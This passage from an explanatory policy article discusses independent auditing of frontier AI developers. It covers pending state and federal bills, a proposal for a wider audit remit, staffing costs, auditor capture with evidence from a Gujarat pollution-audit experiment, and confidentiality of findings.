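- Connecticut has a pilot programme with up to five IVOs. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.
- Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risk from 2028.
- The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.
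- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, also provides for assessments twice a year. It would override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a separate bill in 2025 that would have the Department of Energy test advanced models itself. Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk.

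Most of these measures concern catastrophic risk, so an IVO might never examine a claim about productivity. Kalkar and colleagues want a wider remit that includes how AI systems perform in ordinary workplaces. They work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from more demand for it. To help IVOs resist pressure from developers, they suggest that the IVO record its plan before testing and that an arbitrator settle disputes over access. If the company still withheld evidence, the IVO could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by refusing access.

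A reasonable objection to frequent audits is that they take a lot of staff time. METR needed about half a person-year to study one question at one company. At that rate, studying five questions at six companies twice a year would take about 30 person-years annually, enough to occupy most of the EU's 36-person evaluation unit. Developers worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford this, but there may not be enough qualified people, and auditors would have less time for other safety work. Limiting frequent audits to the most consequential claims would help.

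Capture is harder to prevent. If developers choose and pay their IVOs, an IVO that wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Connecticut's court benefit could make a lenient verdict more valuable, and the immunity in the Great American AI Act would remove one reason to be careful.

Evidence from another industry suggests that changing who pays auditors can make them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their emissions. Kalkar and colleagues also favour a common fund. AI audits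 require more judgment than pollution readings, so rechecking them would be harder, but a second IVO could still repeat part of the work.

Every additional auditor also increases the chance of a leak. Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks and controlled computer environments, and an IVO that mishandled secrets would lose its licence. The company and the licensing body would receive the full findings, while the public would receive a shorter statement of the result and its limits. Competitors would then learn little, but outside researchers could not check the IVO's reasoning. Publishing the test plan and the number of results on each side would let them check at least part of it.
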